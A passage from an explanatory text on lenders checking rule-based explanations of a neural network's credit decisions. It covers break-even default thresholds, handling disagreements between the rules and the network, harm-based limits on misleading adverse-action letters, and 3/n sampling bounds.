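For rules that decide, the threshold can come from the cost of wrong decisions. Suppose a lender earns $600 on each loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,400 on each default. If p is the share of borrowers who default, the lender breaks even when

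5,400p = 600(1 − p)

which gives p = 10%. An approval rule whose borrowers default more often than that loses money. The lender can apply this limit to Rules 2 and 3 separately, wherever they came from, though it says nothing about losses to people whom the rules wrongly refuse.

The third lender, which uses rules to explain its network's decisions, can avoid one kind of error in its letters. Before sending a letter, its software can compare the rules' decision with the network's. If the network refuses someone the rules would approve, a credit officer works out the reason by hand. In the earlier test, there were 45 such refusals among 1,000 applicants, so with 50,000 applicants a year, officers would handle about 2,250. If the lender always makes this comparison, low fidelity adds to its staff costs but doesn't cause errors in those applicants' letters.

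A letter can still give the wrong reason if the rules and the network both lead to refusal but on different grounds. To find such letters, the lender can change the factor that the letter names and run the network again. For someone refused under Rule 1, the lender would lower her debt ratio to just below 0.45 and check whether the network's decision matches what the four rules predict. If she earns 60, the rules predict approval. If she earns 30 and has been in her job for two years, she would still be refused under Rule 4, so the lender would also need to change her income or job record to test whether her debts mattered.

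The lender then needs a limit on the share of misleading letters. Suppose that one in ten people who get a misleading letter acts on it, at an average cost of $4,000 in wasted effort and delay. The expected harm is $400 per misleading letter. If an officer can check a letter thoroughly for $20, then automatic letters do more harm than checking would cost once the share of misleading ones exceeds

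20 / 400 = 5%

At an expected harm of $2,000 per letter, the limit would be 1%. The estimate of harm is the weakest part of this calculation, and the lender has a motive to keep it low because applicants bear the harm while the lender pays the officers. Someone outside the lending department should approve the estimate, and the lender should use the higher end of the plausible range if that range is wide.

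The 3/n bound gives the number of letters to check. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% are misleading, the lender needs 60 randomly chosen letters with no errors, or 93 with one error. A limit of 1% requires 300 letters with no errors. The lender should run this test separately for each rule it quotes. It should fix the limit and the sample size before looking at any results, or it may choose a limit that the rules already meet.

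A lender can stop checking every letter if the error rate is below the 5% limit, but it may not send letters it knows are wrong. Although Regulation B excuses some inadvertent clerical and electronic errors, a lender could hardly call a known fault in its explanations inadvertent. If the test finds a group of applicants who get the wrong reason, the lender has to correct their letters even if the overall error rate is below the limit.

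Sampling becomes impractical when the tolerable error rate is very low. If a wrong explanation could lead a pilot or doctor to a fatal mistake, the tolerable rate might be one in a million, and demonstrating that rate by the same method would take about three million checks without an error. The developer then needs a proof that the explanation is correct, or a system that stays safe when the explanation is wrong.
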